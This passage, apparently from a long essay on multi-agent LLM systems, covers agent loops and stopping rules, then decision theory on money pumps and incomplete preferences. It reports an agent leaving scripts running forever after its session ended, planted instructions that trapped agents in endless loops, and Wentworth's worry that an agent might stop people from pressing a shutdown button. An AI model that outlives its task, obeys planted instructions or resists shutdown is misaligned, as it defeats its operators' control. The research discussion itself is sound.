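| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0% | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0% | 0.7% | 9.2% |
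| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Larger models mostly loop less, and the largest hardly loop at all. The larger Qwen model on the grid is one exception. The loop ratio also misses some loops. It is zero for an agent that goes up and down, then left and right, then up and down again, because the agent never performs the same cycle twice in a row.

Repetition isn't always harmful. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used the categories of Cemri and colleagues to study single agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. They compared successful and failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash and found that step repetition was common in both, occurring in 71% of one group and 59% of the other. Incorrect verification distinguished the two groups much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

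Jha and colleagues found that the vast majority of repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent made again without correcting them. They suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring, such as fetching the same data again to examine it in light of a new theory, but they found no evidence that their agents repeated calls productively.

A single agent can therefore loop on its own, but combining components can make a loop longer or shorter, depending on which of them can end it. Suppose a single agent has a 50% chance of stopping in each round, so that it runs for two rounds on average. If it instead has three components, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready to stop in each round, the loop lasts 1.1 rounds on average when any one of them can end it, and eight when all three must be ready in the same round. Requiring a unanimous vote to stop thus has the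 same weakness as requiring one to accept a plan.

An experiment could isolate the effect of composition on looping by running the same model in three setups: a single agent, a single agent told to review its own work, and a planner with a separate critic. The second setup is necessary because reviewing adds rounds whether or not a separate critic does it. All three would need the same tasks, tools, token budget, round limit and measure of looping, such as *TIDE*'s.

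Jha and colleagues built a system in which a language model examines one part of a computer system at a time, while ordinary code decides where to look next and when to stop. They also gave a single agent the same procedure as written instructions. With GPT-5.1, the composite system identified 88.6% of the true cause in at least two of three attempts, compared with 2.9% for the single agent. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 94.3% and zero. Composition greatly improved accuracy here, but the second component was ordinary code, and the comparison did not measure loops.

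The debate designs in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* stop after a fixed number of rounds, but they can still fail. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found similar problems in 3,211 failed runs, including agents that agreed too early. Many of the failures emerged only after the agents first saw one another's answers. Because the collection contains only failed runs, it can't show how often seeing those answers helped. It does suggest that agents that communicate can fail by agreeing too soon as well as by never agreeing.

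### Two agents that talked for nine days

Shapira and colleagues tried to produce endless loops. They ran agents on separate virtual machines, each with its own memory and email account, and access to a shared chat server. They got the idea from an incident in which two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed unable to stop replying to each other. Their alarmed owner shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

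The researchers then made four attempts. In the first, someone who was not the owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

In the second request, each check would itself change the file that Ash was checking. Ash started two background scripts to do the work, reported "Setup Complete!" and ended its turn. Both scripts were written to run forever, even though the conversation was over. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the existing scripts running.

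In the third attempt, Ash and Flux discussed their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. This lasted about six minutes, until Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long exchange. The two agents had instructions to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

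This was an unbounded loop, but it is a poor example of livelock because the agents were doing what they had been told to do, which was to keep the conversation going. It is also weak evidence that agents fall into such loops by themselves, since someone deliberately gave them an instruction with no end point. It is better evidence of a security risk, because that person did not own the agents. Shapira and colleagues also cite experiments in which planted instructions caused endless loops with a success rate above 80%.

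*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. Ash and Flux are consistent with this, but only narrowly. Their conversation moved on to new subjects instead of repeating the same steps, but having separate contexts did not end it.

The loop also used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. At that rate, it would have taken more than four years to use the 10 million tokens that Liu and colleagues' method used on one hard mathematics problem. A limit on token use might not have stopped the loop for years, while a time limit could have ended it within a day. Neither limit would have stopped the background scripts unless it also covered the processes that the agent had started.

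### Ways to end a loop, and what they miss

A limit on rounds is the simplest remedy, and the only one that needs no assumption about the components. It has to cover the outermost loop, and any model or tool call that could hang needs a time limit so that each round ends. The limit is hard to choose because a low one cuts off hard tasks that need more rounds, while a high one wastes money on easy tasks long after they are finished.

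Software can also watch for repeated calls. In a deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory, a repeated state proves that the loop is endless, because the same state always leads to the same next state. But an agent's state includes its conversation, which grows with every step, so the full state may never recur. A detector has to compare something smaller, such as the tool's name and inputs, and a match then suggests an endless loop without proving one. An agent waiting for a program to finish may have good reason to make the same call 20 times, while a stuck agent may go undetected because it words each search slightly differently.

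A third approach is to stop when successive drafts become similar. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this on a writer and a critic that answered questions using supplied passages. A separate model turned each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The loop stopped when the distance between consecutive drafts stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds at the latest.

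One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The four answers had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words, but the distance in meaning between successive answers fell from 0.144 to 0.027 and then to 0.007. The rule stopped the loop after the fourth answer because the meaning was no longer changing much.

On 60 test questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model as both writer and critic, the rule gave these results compared with always running six rounds.

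| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts become similar | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always after three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Always after one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |

Stopping only when the critic approved saved nothing. The similarity rule saved a lot with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed limit of three rounds saved more. The first draft scored at least as well as the sixth, so revision was not helping on these questions. The experiment therefore shows little about how well the similarity rule would work in a loop that does improve its answers.

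Shrivastava also tried a version that scored every draft and could stop when the score no longer rose. With scoring, the loop used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds. Choosing the best draft afterward would have raised the average score by 0.115, which suggests that deciding which draft to return matters more than deciding when to stop.

The similarity rule does not guarantee that a loop will end. An earlier version of the project claimed that revision was a *contraction*, meaning that it always brings any two drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. If that factor were two, for example, each change would be at most half the size of the one before, and the drafts would settle. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nothing ensures that a language model revises this way, and the same draft can lead to different revisions. In the test, the distances shrank on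 average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs. Shrivastava could prove only that the loop ends within the round limit, and that proof relies solely on the round counter.

The similarity rule can fail to catch an oscillating planner. If the planner alternates between two very different drafts, each is far from the one before, so the rule never applies. Comparing each draft with all earlier ones would detect the oscillation. The rule can also apply when it should not, because changing 300 seconds to 75 in the shop's settings may hardly affect the measured meaning of a long plan, even though it decides whether the plan passes.

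The diagnostic system that Jha and colleagues built limits reversals directly. It labels each part of a computer system as healthy, the origin of a fault, or a symptom of a fault elsewhere. When one label changes, the system re-examines the neighbouring parts. Their labels may then change too, which causes the first part to be examined again. If a label flips too many times, the controlling code replaces it with "Defer", which is final. The code also examines each part at most five times by default, so a system with 100 parts needs at most 500 examinations. If the run ends without finding an origin, the code ranks the remaining candidates and reports the result to the operator as uncertain.

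## A committee with vetoes as an agent with incomplete preferences

A round limit ends a loop, but it doesn't show whether the agent did well by its own preferences. The usual test is whether a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades, can leave the agent worse off by its own ranking. A panel that decides by majority can fail this test, but one whose members all have vetoes passes the simplest version, even though it can't rank some pairs of options. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether these gaps in its preferences harm such an agent in less obvious ways.

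### The money pump against cycles

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a new professor in 1955 and a dean with three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small drop in pay, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean charges $20 each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor ends up with contract A again and $60 less.

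Majorities of the online shop's three critics also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each change of plan costs $20 in computing, the panel will spend $60 to return to the plan it started with, and the cycle can then repeat.

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can avoid this version. It can predict that it would accept the last exchange, so it stops at C. But foresight doesn't help with a different series of offers. Suppose the panel has plan A, and the planner first offers to drop all further proposals for $20. If the panel refuses, the planner proposes B, and if it refuses that too, the planner proposes C. The panel could keep A for free by refusing everything, but it can predict that it would accept C at the last step. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and the panel would accept B. So the first step is a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. A majority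 prefers A to B by more than $20, so the panel pays $20 for the plan it already has.

Coherence arguments extend this reasoning from cycles to every departure from utility maximization. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) describes the version common in AI safety. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise is that certain theorems imply an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that sufficiently advanced agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility. The money pump against cycles supports part of the first premise, but it does not apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps and no cycles.

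### Two members and four pizzas

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent, a committee that is choosing a pizza and changes its order only if both members approve. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms. The other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. Their utilities could be as follows.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
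| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any trade that lowers its own utility. The next table shows the result of each of the 12 possible trades, with the current pizza on the left.

| Current pizza | To cheese | To pepperoni | To mushroom | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | – | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Pepperoni | Pepperoni member vetoes | – | Pepperoni member vetoes | Accepted |
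| Mushroom | Mushroom member vetoes | Mushroom member vetoes | – | Accepted |
| Both | Both veto | Mushroom member vetoes | Pepperoni member vetoes | – |

No utility function u fits these answers. The committee refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom. An indifferent utility maximizer would be willing to swap, so the refusal requires u(pepperoni) > u(mushroom). But the committee also refuses to trade mushroom for pepperoni, which requires u(mushroom) > u(pepperoni).

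The small-improvement test, applied earlier to plans A+ and B, shows that the committee's missing preference is a gap rather than a tie. An indifferent agent could also keep what it has, but it would trade it for a slightly improved alternative. The pepperoni member would veto trading pepperoni for mushroom even if extra mushrooms made the mushroom pizza slightly better. By the same test, the standoffs in Gibbard's oligarchies are gaps, although his theorem treats them as ties. The test relies on assumptions about how a rational agent chooses, and *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which ones it needs.

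The committee's final choice depends on what it starts with and on the order of the offers. If it has a cheese pizza and someone offers pepperoni and then mushroom, it ends with pepperoni. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends with mushroom.

But no series of trades can leave the committee with a pizza that any member likes less than the one it started with, because every accepted trade leaves each member's utility the same or higher. The majority panel, by contrast, could move by a series of votes to a plan that all its members thought was much worse.

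Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Its traders accept an exchange only if none of them loses, so the market wastes nothing. But the market generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. Two markets with the same prices today can therefore respond differently to the same offer.

### From preferences back to a committee

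*Why Subagents?* also claims the converse, that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. The committee has one member for each complete ranking of the options that agrees with the agent's preferences wherever the agent has any. If the agent prefers x to y, every member does too. If the agent has no preference between them, at least one member prefers x and at least one prefers y, so a trade in either direction would be vetoed.

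Usually a smaller committee is enough. The smallest number of members that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas. From worst to best, the members could rank them as follows:

- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both
- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both

These members differ from the original two, since the first prefers mushroom to cheese and the original pepperoni member was indifferent between them. The committee still accepts and refuses exactly the same trades. A third member that only counted toppings could join without changing any result, and a program with no members could behave identically by looking up the 12 answers in a table. So matching an agent's behaviour with a committee is no evidence that the agent contains such parts.

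Wentworth goes further and suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee. He bets that a complete brain scan would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than one. The mathematics can't show that these optimizers exist, though a scan might. Inferring the gaps in a composite agent's preferences from its components' vetoes is much safer than inferring components from behaviour, because the designer put the components there and the log records their vetoes.

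The converse claim also requires transitive preferences. Wentworth ensures this by counting any chain of preferences as a preference. Direct votes may not be transitive: in the earlier example with a quota of four out of five, A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. This can't happen in a committee where every member has a veto, because if all the members approve a change from C to B and a change from B to A, they would also all approve a change from C to A.

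Wentworth left open how the claim extends to uncertain outcomes, but Nau had already studied a related question in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the remaining axioms yield a set of expected-utility functions instead of just one. In this version, the committee's members can disagree about how likely events are as well as how good the outcomes would be.

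### A gain that the vetoes block

The veto rule protects the committee from losing what it has, but the committee can still miss an improvement that every member prefers. Suppose the shop's critics all have vetoes, and plan A+ is a version of plan A that is slightly better by all three standards. Plan C is no longer available, and the critics score the other plans as follows.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Simplicity |
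|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The critics agree only that A+ is better than A. A careless agent might accept any trade unless all three critics prefer what it already has. If it starts with A+, it trades A+ for B because the safety critic prefers B, then trades B for A because the other two critics prefer A. It ends up with A when it could have kept A+. The veto rule prevents this loss because the speed and simplicity critics block the first trade.

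Suppose the agent has A and can reach A+ only through B. For example, the improved way of storing results might need the new database index that plan B builds. The speed and simplicity critics veto the change from A to B. Even if the agent already had B, the safety critic would veto the change to A+. The agent therefore keeps A, although all three critics prefer A+ to A.

This is called a *single-sweetening* money pump, because one option is a slightly improved version of another. Thornley points out that Wentworth's veto rule is dominated here. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell retract Wentworth's earlier claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, and argue that the members would agree to a contract that fills the gaps in the committee's preferences.

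In preference theory, this refusal is the counterpart of deadlock. Each critic judges its own interests correctly, yet together they block every step towards something they all want. A single vote on both steps together would pass unanimously, but changing the order of separate votes would not help, because at least one critic opposes each step. This deadlock is harder to notice than one caused by locks, because the agent answers every proposal promptly and its log looks like that of an agent that simply prefers plan A.

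A veto does not always cause such a loss. If A and B are the only available plans, keeping A is not dominated, because the critics disagree about which is better. The veto rule misses a unanimous improvement only when the path to it passes through a plan that some critic opposes.

### Remembering and looking ahead

Thornley's answer to the coherence argument begins with what the theorems prove. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity. The third, *independence*, is that mixing each of two options with the same chance of another option doesn't reverse the preference between them. The fourth, *continuity*, rules out options so good or so bad that no difference in probability can compensate for them. The theorem is not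 about dominated strategies, and it assumes completeness instead of deriving it. The complete class theorem, also often cited in these arguments, does concern dominated strategies, but it too assumes completeness and transitivity.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Thornley's post that a coherence theorem is easy to prove, namely that an agent who can't be money-pumped has no preference cycles. Thornley agreed but replied that an agent without cycles can still fail to maximize utility. Shah then accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found the definition odd. They disagreed mostly about what to call a coherence theorem, since both thought that completeness needs a separate argument.

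Thornley also proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. The careless agent turned down A+ when it took B, so under this policy it would refuse to trade B for A.

The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can predict the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent passes up X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and Y is worse than X. The policy then requires Z, which would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then both Y and Z would be worse than X, and the agent would have kept X.

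This policy concerns only past refusals, so it doesn't help an agent that has A and has never been offered A+. Thornley later proposed the *Caprice rule*, which also covers future trades. The agent lists every available sequence of trades and rules out any sequence if another leads to a result that is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the single-sweetening case, the possible results are A, B and A+. The rule excludes ending with A because A+ is better by every utility function, so the agent trades A for B and then either stops or continues to A+.

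This solution has a drawback for a real committee that it would not have for an agent without parts. The veto rule guarantees that no critic ends up with a plan it scores lower than the one it started with. The Caprice rule, however, allows the agent to stop at B, which the speed and simplicity critics score at 1, after starting from A, which they score at 10. The panel could restore the guarantee by voting on whole sequences and letting each critic veto any sequence that ends with a plan it scores lower than A. Only the sequence leading to A+ would then improve on A. But B is the plan the safety critic scores highest, so that critic would have to give up its veto over the second step, from B to A+.

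Looking ahead also requires knowing which offers will come. Suppose that after moving to B, the agent gets the chance to move to A+ with probability p. If the critics judge risky prospects by their expected score, the speed and simplicity critics score the move at 11p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 10p. This exceeds their current 10 points only if p is above 90%. The safety critic favours the move at any probability. Below 90%, the panel again has a gap, and refusing to move is not dominated in terms of the critics' expected scores. Thornley adds that if an agent misses a gain because it didn't know about the offer, the problem may be its knowledge, not its preferences.

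### Can an agent keep its gaps?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated strategies. The proof requires only that the preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next, so they need not be transitive. The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, it considers the plans that are still acceptable and rejects any that another of them dominated at an earlier step. The rule breaks ties and fills gaps but never overrides a preference.

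Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when it knows the outcomes of its choices. This holds both for an agent that makes a plan and reconsiders it at every step and for one that reasons backward from its last choice. The results extend to uncertain outcomes, although for the planning agent they assume that the probability of each event is independent of what the agent intends to do afterwards. Petersen also shows that an agent that reasons backward without the rule's memory can still end up with dominated results.

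But memory could gradually remove the gaps. An agent that has turned down A+ for B must afterwards choose B over A, as if it preferred B. After enough refusals, it might behave like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it does not occur when the agent knows all its possible choices from the start. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the water. An observer can now predict what it will do, but this doesn't show the mule preferred water when it set off.

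Petersen proves a limit on the trammelling that unforeseen choices can cause. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes. Then the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. With A and A+ in one class and B in another, it can always choose either A+ or B. The limit does not cover the pizza committee, because the committee can compare cheese with both pepperoni and mushroom but cannot compare pepperoni with mushroom.

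In a discussion below Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves the completion of preferences to the beginning. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters for Thornley's proposal to build agents with no preference about when people shut them down. Wentworth worries that such an agent might happen to choose a plan in which no one presses the shutdown button, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen replied that several plans were equally open at the start, so an agent offered A, A+ and B twice might choose B the first time and A+ the second. Petersen also said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to prevent agents from interfering with the button.

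The two positions concern different questions. Petersen's result shows that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences across separate decisions without accepting losses, but not that it will stay neutral while carrying out a plan. A lack of neutrality during a plan isn't a defect for the shop, since the agent has to stick with one plan to finish the search page.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

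Gustafsson makes the strongest case for completeness. His arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they depend on this case too. He accepts that the careless agent's loss proves little, because nothing forces the agent to make either trade, so he constructs a series of offers that seems to force an agent with gaps to pay. Suppose an agent holds A and has a gap between A and B that fees of a dollar or two don't close.

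| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps A but pays $1 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps A but pays $2 | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets B for free | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Gets B but pays $1 | Keeps A for free |

The argument works backward from offer 4, where the agent has no preference between A for free and B with a $1 fee, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B and a $1 fee, which is worse than B for free, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B for free, so it would accept offer 3 as a precaution. At offer 2, it would then be choosing between A with a $2 fee and B for free, and again it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with A and a $2 fee instead of a $1 fee, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A with a $1 fee. So it pays $1 at the first offer, although refusing all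 four offers would have kept A for free.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the trap. If it has turned down B for free at offer 3, it won't pay for B at offer 4, so it can safely refuse every offer. Gustafsson rules out this solution with *Decision-Tree Separability*, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach. At offer 4, the agent can no longer get B for free, and Gustafsson regards its earlier refusal as a sunk cost.

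A critic of incomplete preferences could also make a case that doesn't rely on trades. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears argue that two principles together rule out many forms of incomplete value. The first is that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second concerns gambles that are better for some people and equally good for everyone else.

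A similar conflict arises for the pizza committee. Suppose each member assigns a utility of 0.4 to a pizza with a little of each topping. A coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the toss. But whichever pizza they get, one of them would have preferred the mixed one. The committee therefore prefers the toss to the mixed pizza, even though neither possible result is one that both members prefer to the mixed pizza. This is a reason to question the committee's preferences, but it doesn't show that anyone could take its money.

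### The premises that decide the dispute

The dispute about money pumps depends mainly on whether to accept Decision-Tree Separability, which forbids an agent's later choices from depending on what it has already refused. If the principle holds, Gustafsson's four offers make an agent with incomplete preferences lose money, but otherwise the agent can take its past refusals into account and avoid the loss without acting against any of its preferences.

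The premise is more plausible as a standard of rationality than as a prediction about machines. Gustafsson wants to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, so it doesn't matter to him whether anyone ever makes the four offers. The coherence argument in AI safety works only if advanced agents actually have complete preferences. Thornley points out that it therefore depends on the assumption that such agents won't use their memory of refused options, even though this memory would protect them. That assumption is hard to defend, because a computer can easily remember a refusal.

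Memory protects an agent with cyclic preferences less easily than one with gaps. The panel that paid $20 to stop further proposals could have avoided the fee only by going against a majority at some step. To keep A for free, it would have had to refuse C at the last step, although a majority prefers C to A. To get B, it would have had to refuse A with the fee, which a majority prefers to B. To get C, it would have had to refuse B, which a majority prefers to C. An agent with gaps needs its plan only to settle choices that its preferences leave open, so the case against cycles is much stronger than the case against gaps.

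Foresight is the other important premise, and it matters most for the gains the veto rule misses. An agent following Thornley's policy needs only a record of past refusals to avoid the careless agent's loss. But to reach A+ through B, the agent must know, or at least think it very likely, that A+ will be available. An agent that discovers its options one at a time may miss many such gains, whether or not this counts as a defect in its preferences.

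Many composite agents lack the memory that Thornley's policy needs. Rethlas, for example, starts its verifier afresh in every round. If a shop's critics worked this way and the agent accepted any change that they didn't unanimously oppose, it could trade A+ for B and then B for A without any component detecting the loss. Ordinary code could prevent this by storing the critics' scores for every plan the agent has turned down and blocking any new plan that every critic scores lower than one of those plans.

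## The argument that a committee will merge into a single maximizer

Remembering rejected plans protects a committee from losses, but it doesn't recover the gains that vetoes block. The online shop's critics all prefer plan A+ to plan A, but their vetoes block both steps of the route through plan B. They would all benefit from agreeing in advance to allow both steps. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that capable agents will make such agreements, and that a group of them will therefore act like a single utility maximizer.

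In one of Soares's examples, Alice and Bob can each veto any trade offered to them. One trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Each trade on its own would harm one of them, who would veto it. But if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would gain one pepper overall.

The members don't always need a side payment. Suppose Alice and Bob will get one of two offers with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, and in the other, the reverse happens. They can agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes. Soares concedes that many existing systems miss such gains, and that utility functions alone don't determine how to divide them. The members also need some shared idea of what is fair.

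### How the contract works

*Why Not Subagents?* develops this position into a general argument about committees with vetoes:

1. Some committees prefer y to x but cannot rank z against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*.
2. The members of such a committee can agree in advance to give up certain vetoes, in a way that leaves each of them better off on average.
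3. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, because the members have a reason to change them.
4. Any other preferences without cycles fit a utility function.
5. A committee whose members have made every beneficial agreement therefore acts as a utility maximizer.

The shop's critics fit this pattern, with A as x, A+ as y and B as z. Wentworth and Lorell use a new pizza committee with two members, John and David.

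| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. In the proposed contract, each gives up his veto.

Whether both benefit depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they expect 100 pizzas, half mushroom and half anchovy, with at most one offer per pizza. They can swap 10 of the mushroom pizzas for anchovy and 30 of the anchovy pizzas for pepperoni.

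| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 150 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40 | 30 | 30 | 190 | 200 |
| John gives up the veto, and David does so with probability 1/3 (average) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 210 | 160 |

David would refuse the simple contract, because it replaces too many anchovy pizzas with pepperoni. The lottery solves this by keeping the average number of anchovy pizzas at 50. On average, its only effect is to turn ten mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both members prefer.

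The same method works for other frequencies. John's concession raises the number of anchovy pizzas and David's lowers it. If one concession has a larger effect, the member making it does so with a probability below 1, chosen so that the two effects cancel.

The members draw lots once, when they sign. If David gives up the veto, the committee ranks the pizzas sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If David keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked against each other, but both now rank below sausage and above mushroom. A utility function can give those two the same number. Wentworth and Lorell allow a maximizer to refuse swaps between options with equal numbers, since even a small trading cost would justify refusing.

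This also explains why only strongly incomplete preferences cause trouble. Suppose the committee doesn't rank x against z, or z against y. If it ranked y above x, its preferences would be strongly incomplete. Without that pattern, x and y must be unranked too, so the options fall into groups whose members are all unranked against one another. Transitivity then puts the groups in a single order, so a utility function can assign each group a number. However, this ranks only definite outcomes, and an expected-utility maximizer must also rank gambles consistently.

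### Foresight and Thornley's objection

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a tension in their setup, where the members look ahead when they sign the contract but afterwards judge each swap only by its immediate result. This could happen if a designer, evolution or training sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Otherwise, the members should value a pizza partly for what they could later swap it for, and that value would change as the available offers changed.

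Thornley objected in the comments that the argument assumes a short-sighted veto rule. An agent that follows the Caprice rule already takes the improvements it can foresee, so completing its preferences would gain it nothing. An agent that can't foresee an improvement may miss it, but it has no reason to complete its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed.

Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Most trades implicitly have a probability of zero in small examples, and Wentworth suspected that this was why Thornley's agents were indifferent to completing their preferences. Wentworth expected such indifference to matter much less in a world with many possible trades. Thornley answered that the rule still works, because the agent can treat a path with uncertain offers as a gamble.

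Completing preferences may not even reduce the number of missed gains. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent chooses between A and B without knowing what will follow. In half of the cases, choosing B leads to A+, and in the other half, choosing A leads to B+, so the agent misses an improvement half of the time whichever option it commits to. A commitment helps only if some offers are more likely than others. For example, if choosing B led to A+ in 60% of cases, always choosing B would reduce the misses to 40%.

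When an agent has real components, the Caprice rule, like the contract, requires a member to give up a veto. The rule requires this only for a particular sequence of swaps, while the contract makes the concession permanent. Thornley's objection therefore undermines the conclusion that the committee must complete its preferences, but the committee's members still need binding agreements.

Thornley concedes a related problem for designers who want an agent to keep its gaps. The agent may have no reason to resist filling a gap, because doing so never leads it to choose something it currently ranks below an alternative. The gaps could therefore disappear even though the agent gains nothing from losing them.

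Richardson raised a different objection in the comments, using offers in the same 1:3 ratio as the example above. Suppose the committee starts with mushroom and gets one offer of each kind, anchovy first. John always allows the first swap, but David allows the second with probability 1/3, so the committee fails to reach pepperoni two times in three. The reply was that the members might find a better contract than the lottery, and that the argument requires only that some contract improve on the original vetoes.

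### Beliefs, binding promises and bargaining

The members must also expect similar offers. Suppose David expects 5 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni, while John expects 10 of each. If John always gives up his veto, David will accept a contract only if David's probability of conceding in return is below 1/4, and John will accept only if it is above 1/2, so no contract satisfies both. Making John's concession random too doesn't help, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

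A contract based on actual offers could still work. If David allowed one pepperoni swap for each anchovy swap that John allowed, David would expect to gain 5 units and John 10. Wentworth and Lorell likewise suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument hold when beliefs differ, though they don't work out how.

The members must also keep their promises. The lottery benefits both on average, but its result always leaves one of them worse off than without a contract. John's total falls from 150 to 140 if David keeps the veto, and David's falls from 200 to 190 if he gives it up. Whoever loses the draw then has a reason to restore the old vetoes. Drawing lots separately for each offer would make such losses less likely, but David would still do best by accepting John's concessions and then refusing to make any in return.

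Even with shared beliefs and binding promises, the members may fail to agree on terms. If John allows all ten anchovy swaps, both members benefit whenever David allows more than 5 but fewer than 20 of the pepperoni swaps on average. David wants that number close to 5, and John wants it close to 20. If neither gives way, they keep their vetoes and both do worse than they would with a deal. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument assumes this won't happen.

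Private information makes a breakdown more likely, because each member can gain by exaggerating the value of what it gives up. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a version of this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both. They showed that no voluntary procedure without outside subsidy can guarantee that every beneficial trade happens. Critics whose scores are visible to the whole system would avoid this problem, but they could still disagree about how to divide the gain.

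Negotiating and enforcing an agreement also takes resources. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that an outsider could arrange a contract in exchange for part of the gain. They apply this to financial markets, reasoning that either a market already acts like a single maximizer or someone could make money by helping it do so. This holds only if the contract is worth more than it costs to arrange.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights

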